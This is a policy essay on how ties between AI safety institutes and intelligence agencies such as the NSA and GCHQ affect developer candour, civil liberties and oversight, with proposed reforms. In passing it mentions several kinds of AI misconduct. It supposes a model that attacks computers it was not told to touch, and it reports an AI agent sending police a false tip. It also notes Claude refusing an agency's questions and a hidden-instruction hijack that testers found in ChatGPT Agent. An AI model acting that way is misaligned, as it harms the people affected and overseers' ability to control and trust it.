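Foreign customers may also object to intelligence links. In 2013, after Edward Snowden revealed that the NSA collected data from American internet companies, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington research group, forecast that American cloud providers could lose $22 billion to $35 billion in sales over three years. The providers kept growing quickly, so the forecast was probably too high, though they might have grown faster without the scandal. A foreign bank choosing an AI model today has more reason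 to worry about losing access to it than about who tested it, since Washington showed in June 2026 that it could cut off foreign users.

That month the government also gave developers reason to fear restrictions on their launches. The Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Two White House offices then asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never before asked an American company to restrict a model ahead of its launch. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, publicly warned against restricting access to the best American models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to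 frontier AI* cited a CNBC report that companies would need explicit approval for their lists of partners, although a White House official denied that the government approves releases.

A developer that reports an alarming result a week before launch might therefore give officials a reason to intervene. Intelligence agencies are only part of this problem. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, imposed the ban on Anthropic's models, so even a purely civilian institute would be close to officials who can stop a release.

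Developers may also worry that the armed forces and intelligence agencies would use test results for their own purposes. A model's score on a hacking test shows how useful it would be in an operation, and a test of what it refuses to do shows where the developer's limits would get in the way.

### Why they might say more

Intelligence agencies can offer things that a small institute cannot, such as vetted staff, secure computers and knowledge of which foreign groups steal companies' files. A developer that receives a useful warning from an agency has a reason to answer its next question. Anthropic's work on nuclear safeguards followed this pattern, as a year of government tests led to a list of warning signs that the company could not have written itself. Both sides chose to publicise that partnership, so it may not be typical.

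An intelligence link can also spare developers from dealing with several offices. In June, KEYT, a California television station, reported confusion among AI companies about who was directing policy, because the request to OpenAI came from the White House and the ban on Anthropic from the Commerce Department. A company that doesn't know where its information will end up may tell each office as little as possible. The company might say more if one trusted institute dealt with the agencies on its behalf.

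These reasons can conflict. Suppose a developer learns just before launch that its model sometimes attacks computers it wasn't told to touch. A month's delay would cost the company $300 million. It thinks the chance of a delay is 5% if it keeps quiet and 25% if it tells CAISI, so telling CAISI adds $60 million to the expected cost of delay. But CAISI's advice might cut the chance of a $1 billion accident from 10% to 4%, which would lower the expected cost of an accident by the same amount.

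Now suppose CAISI passes everything to the NSA, and the developer thinks this raises the chance of a delay to 35%. Telling CAISI then has an expected cost of $90 million, and the advice would have to cut the chance of an accident to 1% to be worth as much. The NSA's specialists might make the advice that good. If they read the report but send nothing back, the developer has a reason to keep quiet.

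### Which developers have given access?

The number of developers with CAISI agreements rose from two in August 2024 to five in May 2026, while CAISI's links with the NSA and other security agencies grew through the TRAINS Taskforce, so those links did not put developers off signing. But refusing to sign would look bad, and a developer can sign an agreement, hand over a model and still say nothing about what went wrong during training.

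The British institute had an even more visible link, since Adam Beaumont, from GCHQ, was its interim director when it tested Claude Mythos Preview before release. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release but was evidently willing to give access to a body led by an intelligence official.

UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 in September, after Beaumont had left, but by then the American government was asking developers to let it test new models first. An American official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before partners saw the models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The American government was probably responsible for UK AISI not getting the model, though a count of models shared would record it as Anthropic becoming less open towards Britain.

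The NSA-led testing programme could provide better evidence, because developers would be dealing with an intelligence agency directly. But nobody has published a list of participants. Even if few developers took part, it would be hard to attribute that to concern about intelligence agencies, since most companies had not seen the programme's unpublished terms.

### OpenAI's case for CAISI

OpenAI published the policy paper *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) on 2 June, the day President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. In it, the company asked Congress to make CAISI a permanent body and the government's main institution for the safety of advanced models, with a director who would report to the Commerce Secretary or another senior cabinet member. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told Politico that the company liked the order but would try to persuade Trump to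 give the evaluations to CAISI, which already had a close relationship with OpenAI and Anthropic. He also wanted clear criteria for when the NSA would examine a model more closely. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the order "gets the balance right", according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026).

The paper supports ties between CAISI and the security agencies. It recommends that the agencies lend staff and data on hacking and weapons to CAISI, and that CAISI have access to classified computers. OpenAI said it objected to putting an intelligence agency in charge of the tests, but it was content for such agencies to help.

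OpenAI's preference for CAISI over the NSA may have more to do with avoiding delays than with distrust of spies. Under OpenAI's proposal, the most capable models would have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release, but CAISI could only recommend changes. If it missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. Developers could also show their models to other testers in the meantime. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued in a post quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* that having a civilian agency run mostly unclassified tests was the way to stop them from becoming a licensing system. If OpenAI had expected the NSA to be quicker and less likely to interfere, it might have lobbied for the NSA instead.

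The two leading developers do support some regulation. Eight days after OpenAI's paper, Anthropic proposed letting the government block or reverse the release of models that fail its tests, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. In September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules, as Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. But a company can want rules that bind its rivals and still fear an official's decision about its own next model.

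### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over a contract. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept, and Anthropic refused on the 26th. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), based on a later court opinion, gives these dates.

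On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a significant supply chain risk, a label officials normally reserve for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Contractors also could not use them in work for the department.

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The Pentagon could still refuse to buy Claude, but could not use the dispute to punish the company more widely (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. The majority did not question Anthropic's motives, but held that the 2018 procurement law behind this designation did not require a bad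 motive. The dissenting judge thought it did (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026).

The second designation is still in force. In October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the government in three major cases since 2018. On 20 November the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, called Anthropic's products "definitely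 supply chain risks" in a CNBC interview, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

The evidence the appeals court accepted matters most for candour. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would breach its terms. The court counted such refusals even though Anthropic had since resolved the problems, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the court also relied on Anthropic's "own admission" that it builds restrictions into Claude. Other developers could reasonably conclude that what they disclose about a model's limits, or even about faults they have fixed, can be used against them.

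CAISI's testers need this same information about what a model refuses to do, how its safeguards work and how easily the developer can change them. In a June memorandum on AI in national security, President Trump directed agencies to write contracts ensuring that no company could disable or materially change an AI system they rely on. He also directed them to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that repeatedly show a "pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). A developer might therefore wonder whether the Pentagon would read what it tells CAISI about its control over a model.

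The government learned about Claude's refusals by using Claude, and none of the reported evidence in the case came from CAISI's tests. The dispute may still have affected CAISI. According to Hindustan Times, some officials believed it was why the White House forced out the institute's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, in April.

Anthropic kept cooperating with the government during the dispute. Its agreement with CAISI was still running in May, and on 3 December it joined five other companies at a White House meeting about a voluntary safety accord, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported. But a company in a legal fight with the government has good reason to look helpful. Anthropic says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business, yet it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according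 to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A smaller developer that depended on defence contracts would probably be more cautious about what it volunteered.

### Threat indicators and aviation reports

The Department of Homeland Security has run its automated system for sharing indicators of cyberattacks since 2016. The department's inspector general counted 304 participants in 2020 and 135 in 2022. The number of indicators they shared fell by 93%.

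The NSA probably doesn't explain the decline, because the system had passed information to the NSA's parent, the Defense Department, from the beginning, including in the years when participation was growing. The legal protection for companies that shared was also in force in both years. The inspector general blamed the lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping participants, and found that one important federal agency had stopped sharing because of security concerns. Earlier reviews had found that many indicators came with too little context to be useful, which gave companies little reason to keep contributing. An AI institute that collected incident reports and sent nothing back could lose participants in the same way. The participation count is four years old, however, and the law protecting companies has lapsed twice since.

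Experience in American aviation suggests that it matters who receives a report. In December 1974 the crew of an airliner approaching Washington misunderstood their clearance to descend and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a crew from another airline had nearly made the same mistake, and their airline had warned only its own pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates pilots, set up a confidential reporting scheme in 1975. It soon concluded that pilots would be wary of confessing to the body that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power over pilots, began receiving the reports instead in 1976. NASA removes names and identifying details before it shares a report. The FAA may not use the reports to punish people, except in cases of accidents or crimes, and it waives penalties for many unintentional violations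 if the pilot reports promptly.

NASA received about 400 aviation safety reports a month at first and now receives around 8,000. NASA's role is not the only reason for the increase. Pilots who report also gain protection from penalties, and airlines now run their own programmes that send reports to NASA.

The scheme would be hard to copy for AI. A report about a confusing runway sign could come from any of tens of thousands of people, so it reveals little about its author once NASA has removed the name. Only five developers had agreements with CAISI in May 2026, so a description of a model's behaviour could easily identify its maker. CAISI is also less independent of the officials developers fear than NASA is of the FAA, because it belongs to the department that issued the ban on Anthropic's models. A closer copy would let individual employees of AI companies report anonymously to a body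 that neither regulates nor uses models.

### Other reasons for silence

Developers also keep quiet for reasons unrelated to intelligence agencies. OpenAI took 29 days to report the Medicare intrusion to an agency with no intelligence role. In the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's staff seem to have underestimated the early alerts, so they may not have realized there was anything to report. Commercial secrecy, embarrassment and the risk of lawsuits would still discourage disclosure even if every institute cut its links with intelligence agencies.

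Each explanation predicts a different pattern of silence.

| Explanation | What developers would mostly hold back | When, and from whom |
|---|---|---|
| Links with intelligence agencies | Hacking results and software flaws | Before and after launch, from institutes with close links |
| Fear of a blocked release | Any alarming result | Before launch, from anyone who might tell officials |
| Commercial secrecy | Training methods and future plans | At any time, from all outsiders |
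| Embarrassment or lawsuits | Incidents that harmed other people | Until the facts come out, from all outsiders |

Subject and timing would both help to distinguish fear of intelligence agencies from fear of a delayed release. The NSA's benchmark covers only hacking, so its new role would be a plausible cause if developers volunteered less about hacking after June 2026 but as much as before about biology. But hacking was also the main reason for that month's release restrictions, so researchers would need to look at what developers said after each launch, when they no longer risked a delay. If developers were still quieter about hacking, fear of intelligence agencies would be the better explanation.

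The comparison requires a list of the incidents developers knew about, as well as those they reported. A drop from 20 reports to 10 would be weak evidence of reduced candor if the number of incidents had also halved. The companies that signed the White House accord agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety. If an auditor could read a company's internal incident log, it could count how many entries reached CAISI and how long they took to get there.

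Five developers are too few for firm conclusions. If each were equally likely to report more or less from one year to the next, at least four would report less almost one time in five by chance. To supplement the counts, an independent researcher could interview the employees who decide what to tell CAISI, promising them anonymity, and ask what they last left out and who they feared would read it.

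## Do links with intelligence agencies threaten civil liberties or widen the institutes' mission?

A developer can decide what to tell an institute, but the people who use its models have no say in what the developer shares about them and would rarely find out. Critics of intelligence links also fear that tests of dangerous models help agencies build attack tools, that institutes neglect harms such as bias, and that secrecy prevents the public from holding anyone responsible.

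Some of this has already happened. British ministers took bias off UK AISI's agenda, and White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. But no public evidence shows that an institute has given users' conversations to an intelligence agency, or that an agency has turned an institute's test into a weapon.

### Users' conversations

A model that an institute tests before release has no public users yet, so there are no user conversations to pass on. The White House order on the classified benchmark covers access to models and does not mention users' messages.

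Conversations can reach an institute when a developer reports misuse, but the institute is only one of several routes to intelligence agencies. British law lets a developer write directly to GCHQ, and the American guidance of October 2026 asks developers to notify the NSA as well as CAISI. Cutting an institute's links with intelligence agencies would leave those other routes open.

The danger would grow if reports became routine. If a developer with 100 million users automatically reported one user in 100,000 each week, the institute would receive 1,000 reports a week. If one report in five were right, about 800 would be on people who had done nothing wrong, such as novelists and security students. If the institute copied everything to an agency, the agency could have records on more than 40,000 harmless people within a year. American fusion centers wrote reports on people who had only spoken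 at mosques, so the fear has some basis. AI systems can also make false reports themselves. The Associated Press mentions an AI agent that sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

In Britain, GCHQ would probably need a warrant to keep and examine a collection like that, because the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 generally requires one for large sets of personal data about people who are mostly of no interest to the agencies. A report on one account would not count as such a set.

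Sharing names can also protect people. Officials can ask to see the American names that the NSA hides in its reports, which is called unmasking. They often do this to warn hacking victims, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, an article in Tech Policy Press, objected on different privacy grounds that the government gets early access to systems trained on enormous quantities of data about ordinary citizens. Models sometimes repeat personal details from their training data. But once a model is on sale, anyone can look for such details, so testing it early gives the NSA only a short head start. How the NSA uses AI on the data it already holds is probably a larger privacy question, and it does not depend on any link with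 CAISI.

### Attack tools

Agencies that both protect networks and break into them already face this problem with ordinary software flaws, which they can report to the maker or keep for spying. According to *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026), the United States was one of the earliest and most prolific users of flaws unknown to the maker, and the NSA's own hackers wanted to disclose some of them because they were so dangerous.

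The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. "Equities" here means the competing interests of different agencies. The Trump administration published the process's charter in November 2017, according to FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017).

An agency that finds a new flaw reports it to a secretariat at the NSA, which tells the other members, including the CIA and the Commerce, Treasury, State and Homeland Security departments. Members have five working days to say whether the flaw affects their work and whether they agree with what the finder wants to do. If they disagree, they negotiate, and if that fails, a board votes. They weigh the number of people who use the software and the damage an attacker could do against the flaw's value for spying, the interests of American companies and relations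 with allies. If the government decides to disclose the flaw, it normally tells the maker within seven working days. If it keeps the flaw secret, the board reconsiders the decision every year.

The harm from keeping software flaws secret is well documented. The Washington Times (2017) reported that the US government lost control of classified hacking tools, which others used in large attacks that year. The best-known attack, WannaCry, disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts by using a Windows flaw that the NSA had kept secret for years. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

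An official defended the process by saying the government had "given up some really exquisite capabilities" to protect the public. In its first public count, the government said it had disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 financial year, but it did not say how many it had kept.

No published process exists for making the same choice about abilities found in AI models, and the equities process covers them only in part. For example, CAISI and the NSA might test a model that a developer has lent them.

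If the model finds a new flaw in widely used software, the charter would normally apply, but it exempts flaws that the government learns about under agreements restricting disclosure. Executive Order 14409 promises developers nondisclosure terms. The administration has not published them, so outsiders cannot tell whether a flaw found with a lent model would go to the board.

The testers might instead find a way to hijack the model. CAISI found such a weakness in ChatGPT Agent and told OpenAI, which fixed it. The charter excludes the misuse of a product's normal features, and its drafters were not thinking of chatbots. The NSA could argue that this exclusion covers tricking a model with hidden instructions, and keep the technique for use against a foreign ministry's AI agent.

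The charter clearly does not cover the discovery that a model is good at hacking. The choice also differs from the one about a software flaw, which loses most of its value to the NSA once the maker repairs it. The NSA could tell a developer how well its model attacks Windows networks and still use the model. The conflict is over telling the public. When the NCSC used UK AISI's results to urge organisations to fix known flaws within hours, foreign organisations that GCHQ might want to spy on could read the advice too.

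AI could also overwhelm the existing process. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws found by Claude Mythos to software maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin from the security organisation disclose.io. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The 530 reported flaws are almost 14 times as many as the government disclosed in a whole year, and a committee that discusses each flaw for days could not handle that many.

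The 455 unfixed flaws pose a second danger, because a list of them would help an attacker. Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse the order created, collects such lists to get warnings and repairs to defenders quickly, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026). The order gives the NSA a consulting role in setting up the clearinghouse, but does not specify whether the agency may use a reported flaw before the maker has repaired it. As *Policy Pulse* pointed out, the order also sets no rules for how flaws found by AI should reach defenders.

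There is little evidence that the institutes' tests have helped government hackers. The NSA has reportedly used Mythos to look for weaknesses in foreign networks, and CPO Magazine cites reports that the NSA and CISA used it on the government's own code. But the NSA appears to have obtained the model for its own use, not through CAISI's tests. Those tests could still help the agency by showing it how to get the best performance from a model. They can also produce attack code. CAISI and UK AISI, for example, had models write working attacks on known flaws in Chrome, though that code is useful mainly against people who have not updated their browsers.

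When President Trump rescinded Memorandum 25, its safeguards against confusing chemical and biological tests with weapons development lapsed.

### Bias and crime

In February 2025, the UK government announced UK AISI's new name in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, which said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Peter Kyle, the Technology Secretary, also said its work "won't change". Ministers told Parliament that the new name reflected what the team had always focused on, according to UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

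These assurances are inconsistent with the institute's earlier plans. In 2023 the government listed biased outputs and discrimination among the things it would test for, and in February 2024 the institute published a study of bias in language models. Ministers had therefore dropped the work on bias, although security had always been the larger part of the institute's work.

A critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* welcomed quick action on crime but was "deeply concerned" that the government had cut bias out of the institute's remit. He said this could leave a range of harms the government had promised to tackle unaddressed. Thian's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* describes similar complaints in comments on the institute's LinkedIn page.

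The AI Now Institute, an American research group, made a criticism distinct from the complaints about bias, though people often group them together. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), was worried about the partnership with the defence laboratory Dstl, warning that superficial testing could make AI systems appear ready for military use before they were, and that adversaries could extract sensitive data from them. She wanted evaluators to be insulated from partnerships with industry. The government had announced its agreement with Anthropic on the same day.

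UK AISI does not certify any system as safe, and its reports list their limits at length, which partly answers Khlaaf's criticism. But a ministry that wanted to buy a model could still quote a good result and leave out the limits.

In his letter to Chi Onwurah, Kyle answered the complaint about bias by saying that his department was dealing with it through its work on AI assurance (checking that organisations use AI responsibly) and through projects such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge. The government launched that competition in 2023 with up to £400,000, well under 1% of what UK AISI gets in a year. Money for assurance would narrow the gap, but the competition alone could not replace a testing programme. In July 2026 Andy Burnham broke up the department whose work Kyle had cited.

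Intelligence links probably did not cause the change, because the director of GCHQ was already advising the institute when the government put bias on its list. The political mood had changed by February 2025, when Britain and the United States refused to sign an international declaration calling for ethical and inclusive AI, days before the renaming. In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, President Trump told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risks. Intelligence links may still make such a change harder to reverse, because an institute that hires people with security clearances will have fewer staff who know about discrimination.

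Ministers widened the institute's mission when they announced a criminal misuse team along with the new name. Nothing published shows the team investigating individuals, but ministers created it without asking Parliament, so they could also give it casework without a vote. Testing whether models can be used for fraud is close to the institute's original job, but examining suspects' accounts for the police would be mission creep.

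UK AISI has continued to study some social questions. Its first report on trends in frontier AI, in December 2025, covered political persuasion and emotional dependence on chatbots. The change of agenda is documented, but nobody has measured whether the decision on bias left discriminatory systems undetected.

### Secrecy and the American measures of 2026

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, objected to the June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) pointed out that Memorandum 25 came with a framework that banned some uses of AI, required extra checks on others and set minimum rules for managing risk. The new memorandum requires respect for constitutional rights and privacy laws but gives agencies little guidance on how to ensure it. EPIC also objected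 to the new memorandum's reference to the privacy of "American citizens", because noncitizens in the United States have rights too.

EPIC's complaint concerns agencies' use of AI, so it has little to do with their links to CAISI. The older rules on how the NSA handles information still apply, and they protect permanent residents as well as citizens. But Memorandum 25's framework specified which uses officials had to stop. Officials who have only a general instruction to obey the law must decide that for themselves, and outsiders have less to judge their decisions against.

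Hickok's main objection to Executive Order 14409 was that nobody outside government could check the benchmark. She noted that the order requires no unclassified report to Congress, gives the Government Accountability Office no role and does not allow access through freedom of information requests. When the government approves drugs or sets safety rules for cars, it publishes its criteria, and courts and outside experts can review the records. She accepted that keeping the benchmark secret stops adversaries from learning which attacks the government can detect.

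Her list describes the order accurately but overstates its effect. Congress can demand a report, its Government Accountability Office can open a review, and the Freedom of Information Act applies whether or not a president mentions it. But requests for the benchmark would almost certainly fail because it is classified, and the office's auditors have long had trouble getting access to intelligence agencies.

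After President Trump put the Director of National Intelligence in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. He said officials should explain such consequential decisions "in the public eye".

The administration defends the order as protecting people. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents it as a way to strengthen cybersecurity, protect critical infrastructure and keep the American lead in AI. Taking part is voluntary, and the order itself authorises no new surveillance. When the Associated Press asked about CAISI in November, the White House answered that Trump had set up the Force and commissioned a report on AI's risks from his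 science advisers.

These replies explain the purpose of the measures but do not answer the critics' question about who could check them. The loss of CAISI's regular public assessments is a documented harm to public knowledge. Toh's fear that privacy and civil rights will suffer is plausible, but he did not identify anyone harmed by the secrecy.

### Who can look inside

Most oversight bodies can see only one end of a link between an institute and an intelligence agency.

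| Body | What it can examine | What it mostly cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and Security Committee (UK) | GCHQ's policies, spending and operations | UK AISI |
| Investigatory Powers Commissioner (UK) | GCHQ's use of interception and similar powers | UK AISI's tests and agreements |
| House and Senate intelligence committees (US) | The NSA's secret work | CAISI, which other committees oversee |
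| Inspectors general (US) | Their own department or agency, including its secrets | The other department's files |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (US) | Privacy in the government's work against terrorism | Most AI testing |

The Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members, drawn from both Houses of Parliament, who can see secret material. A memorandum of understanding with the Prime Minister lists the bodies the committee oversees, which include GCHQ and two groups of national security officials in the Cabinet Office, but not UK AISI. The committee must submit its reports to the Prime Minister before publication, and he can have sensitive passages removed.

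The Intelligence and Security Committee (2025) complained that the government was moving security work to policy departments without adding them to the memorandum. UK AISI, then in Kyle's department, fits that description. In its *ISC Annual Report 2023–2025 Press Notice* that December, the committee welcomed "first signs of action" on its remit and resources. In April 2026 the minister Dan Jarvis said the Cabinet Office had agreed to the budget increase the committee wanted and was still discussing how the increase should work (Parallel Parliament, *Intelligence and Security Committee*).

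UK AISI is now part of the Cabinet Office, but the move did not add it to the list of bodies that Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee oversees. That committee could ask GCHQ what the institute had shared with it. A Commons committee could question the institute's director, but its members would not normally see answers that were secret.

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner is a senior judge whose office approves warrants and inspects the agencies' records. The Commissioner also reviews GCHQ's decisions about whether to disclose software flaws, a judicial check that the American process lacks. If GCHQ wanted to keep the hypothetical collection of data on 40,000 users, one of the Commissioner's judges would have to approve the warrant, but an institute can send GCHQ a single report without a judge's approval.

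In the United States, the intelligence committees can ask to see the NSA's benchmark, and the law requires agencies to keep them informed of intelligence activities. The NSA might argue that testing a company's model is cybersecurity work, not an intelligence activity, but a committee that controls its budget could insist. Members who learned of a serious fault could not tell the public what it was.

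Inspectors general audit their own departments and can be very thorough. In 2026 the Commerce Department's inspector general examined the software-flaw database run by NIST, CAISI's parent. NIST's severity ratings matched those of independent assessors only 12% of the time, according to *Policy Pulse*, and the backlog had grown from about 13,000 entries to more than 27,000. The NSA's inspector general could test the classified benchmark in the same way and report in secret. Their weakness is that they depend on the president, who dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, including the Defense Department's.

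The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board should have five members from both parties. Trump removed its Democrats in early 2025, leaving only Beth Williams, a Republican. The Record reported that, without a quorum, the board could not open or close projects, although staff could continue approved ones. A court ruled for two of the dismissed members that May, but by April 2026 Williams was again the only member. That month the board published a report supporting the surveillance power known as section 702. Senator Ron Wyden, who opposes warrantless surveillance of Americans, told people not to "fall for it". A board spokesperson replied that rules adopted in 2024, when there was a quorum, allowed staff reports.

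Even a full board would be of limited use here. Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers* reports that Williams has described the board's mission as balancing privacy with the government's efforts to prevent terrorism. The board could examine a programme that searched chatbot conversations for terrorists, but a test of a model's hacking skills would usually fall outside its remit.

A user who suspects that an agency has read their conversations has a better chance of getting an answer in Britain than in the United States. In Britain, anyone can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal without first proving that an agency watched them, and the tribunal can examine secret evidence. In 2015 it ruled that GCHQ's rules for receiving intercepted communications from the NSA had been unlawful until the government described them publicly in 2014. In the United States, the Supreme Court threw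 out a challenge to section 702 in 2013 because the challengers could not show that the government had intercepted their messages.

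## Which arrangements could keep the benefits and limit the risks?

A government that wants better warnings without the drawbacks could leave its intelligence agency in charge and add checks, or give the lead to a civilian institute and require the agencies to help it. Some possible reforms are in bills before the US Congress, while others would need only an instruction from a minister or the president.

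### Outside assessors for the NSA's benchmark

Mingyan Liu objected that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it. To address this, Liu proposed in the same Federation of American Scientists article that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centers to assess the government's tests. Universities, non-profit organisations and companies run these centers under long-term government contracts. Liu's candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Cleared officials would still make the final decision about each model.

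Such centers already have secure buildings and technical staff, so they could look for scoring faults that outsiders cannot see. Liu concedes that another step takes time and money. Rechecking every model would use up part of an already short 30-day window, but the assessors could avoid most of the delay by checking the benchmark before the NSA first used it and again whenever the NSA changed it.

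The centers' contracts restrict outside work, which would keep them independent of AI developers, but they would be less independent of the NSA. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* notes that each center must have a long-term relationship with the agency that supports it. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors. Commerce could choose them instead, or build its own center, as the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* recommends. A new laboratory would probably need years to recruit staff and get them security clearances.

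Liu also wants NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. This would cost little, and a hospital group, for example, could see whether it qualified for early access to a model. However, officials would lose some freedom to choose partners.

### A law and a budget for CAISI

In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously to advance H.R. 9363, a bill that would put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year, twice CAISI's 2026 budget. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount. The larger sum would put CAISI's budget slightly above UK AISI's.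 Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

Under the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), CAISI's director could publish evaluations and send findings directly to the National Security Council. If White House officials wanted to stop publication, as they did in June, Congress would have given that decision to the director. But the Commerce Department would appoint the director and could look for someone more compliant.

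The bill requires CAISI to consult the intelligence agencies but does not require them to respond. It does not restore the 2024 rule that agencies send CAISI their test results within 30 days. CAISI would also have to publish a definition of "covered artificial intelligence system", so the government would have a public definition of AI that matters for national security and a separate secret threshold at the NSA. CAISI could hire at most 15 experts on special terms, and the law would expire after five years.

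### A deadline for tearlines

A law shouldn't force an agency to reveal a source, but it could set a deadline for deciding what to share. An agency with secret information about a threat involving a tested model might have 72 hours to write a tearline (a version that omits sources and methods so it can be shared more widely) or record its reasons for refusing. An auditor with security clearance could read the refusals and check whether the agency was protecting its sources or was just slow.

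The FRONTIER Act, a bill by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would also set a 72-hour deadline, but for a different purpose. Outside verifiers would have that long to tell the Commerce Secretary if they found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

Meeting a deadline would take analysts away from other work, and a hurried analyst might write something too vague to use. The NSA also could not promise to meet the deadline for a report from GCHQ, because GCHQ would have to consent.

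The defence bill that the House passed contains a weaker measure. MeriTalk reports that it would require the government to maintain the ability to share signs of cyber threats in real time, within secrecy rules. The government could have that ability and still take weeks to decide what to share.

### Cleared liaison staff inside the institute

An NSA officer who worked at CAISI could recognise a test result that mattered to the NSA and suggest tests that CAISI had not considered. The arrangement needs only a few people, but they must understand both frontier models and intelligence reports, and such people are scarce.

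Developers might assume that an NSA officer working at CAISI would repeat everything to the NSA. A written agreement could let the officer bring questions into CAISI but take out only test results CAISI had approved. CAISI could hire its own cleared staff instead, but vetting for Top Secret posts takes months.

In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, a collection of comments from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and O'Brien recommend a reserve of experts who already have clearances and can help in an emergency. Many of the best candidates probably work for AI developers, so the government would need rules to stop them from judging their employers' or rivals' models. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes a similar idea, a pilot programme to bring specialists from national laboratories,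 universities and companies into CISA.

### A rule that test data may be used only for defence

Under H.R. 9363, CAISI could not publish information supplied by developers without their consent, and no American government body could use it to regulate their related activities. But the bill does not limit the information to defensive use, so it would not stop the NSA from using a developer's report to plan an operation.

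A defence-only rule would address that worry, and might make developers more willing to report software flaws. The NSA could still buy access to models for its own work, as it appears to have done with Mythos. But it could not use test copies with reduced safeguards, which may be more useful for attacks than the commercial version.

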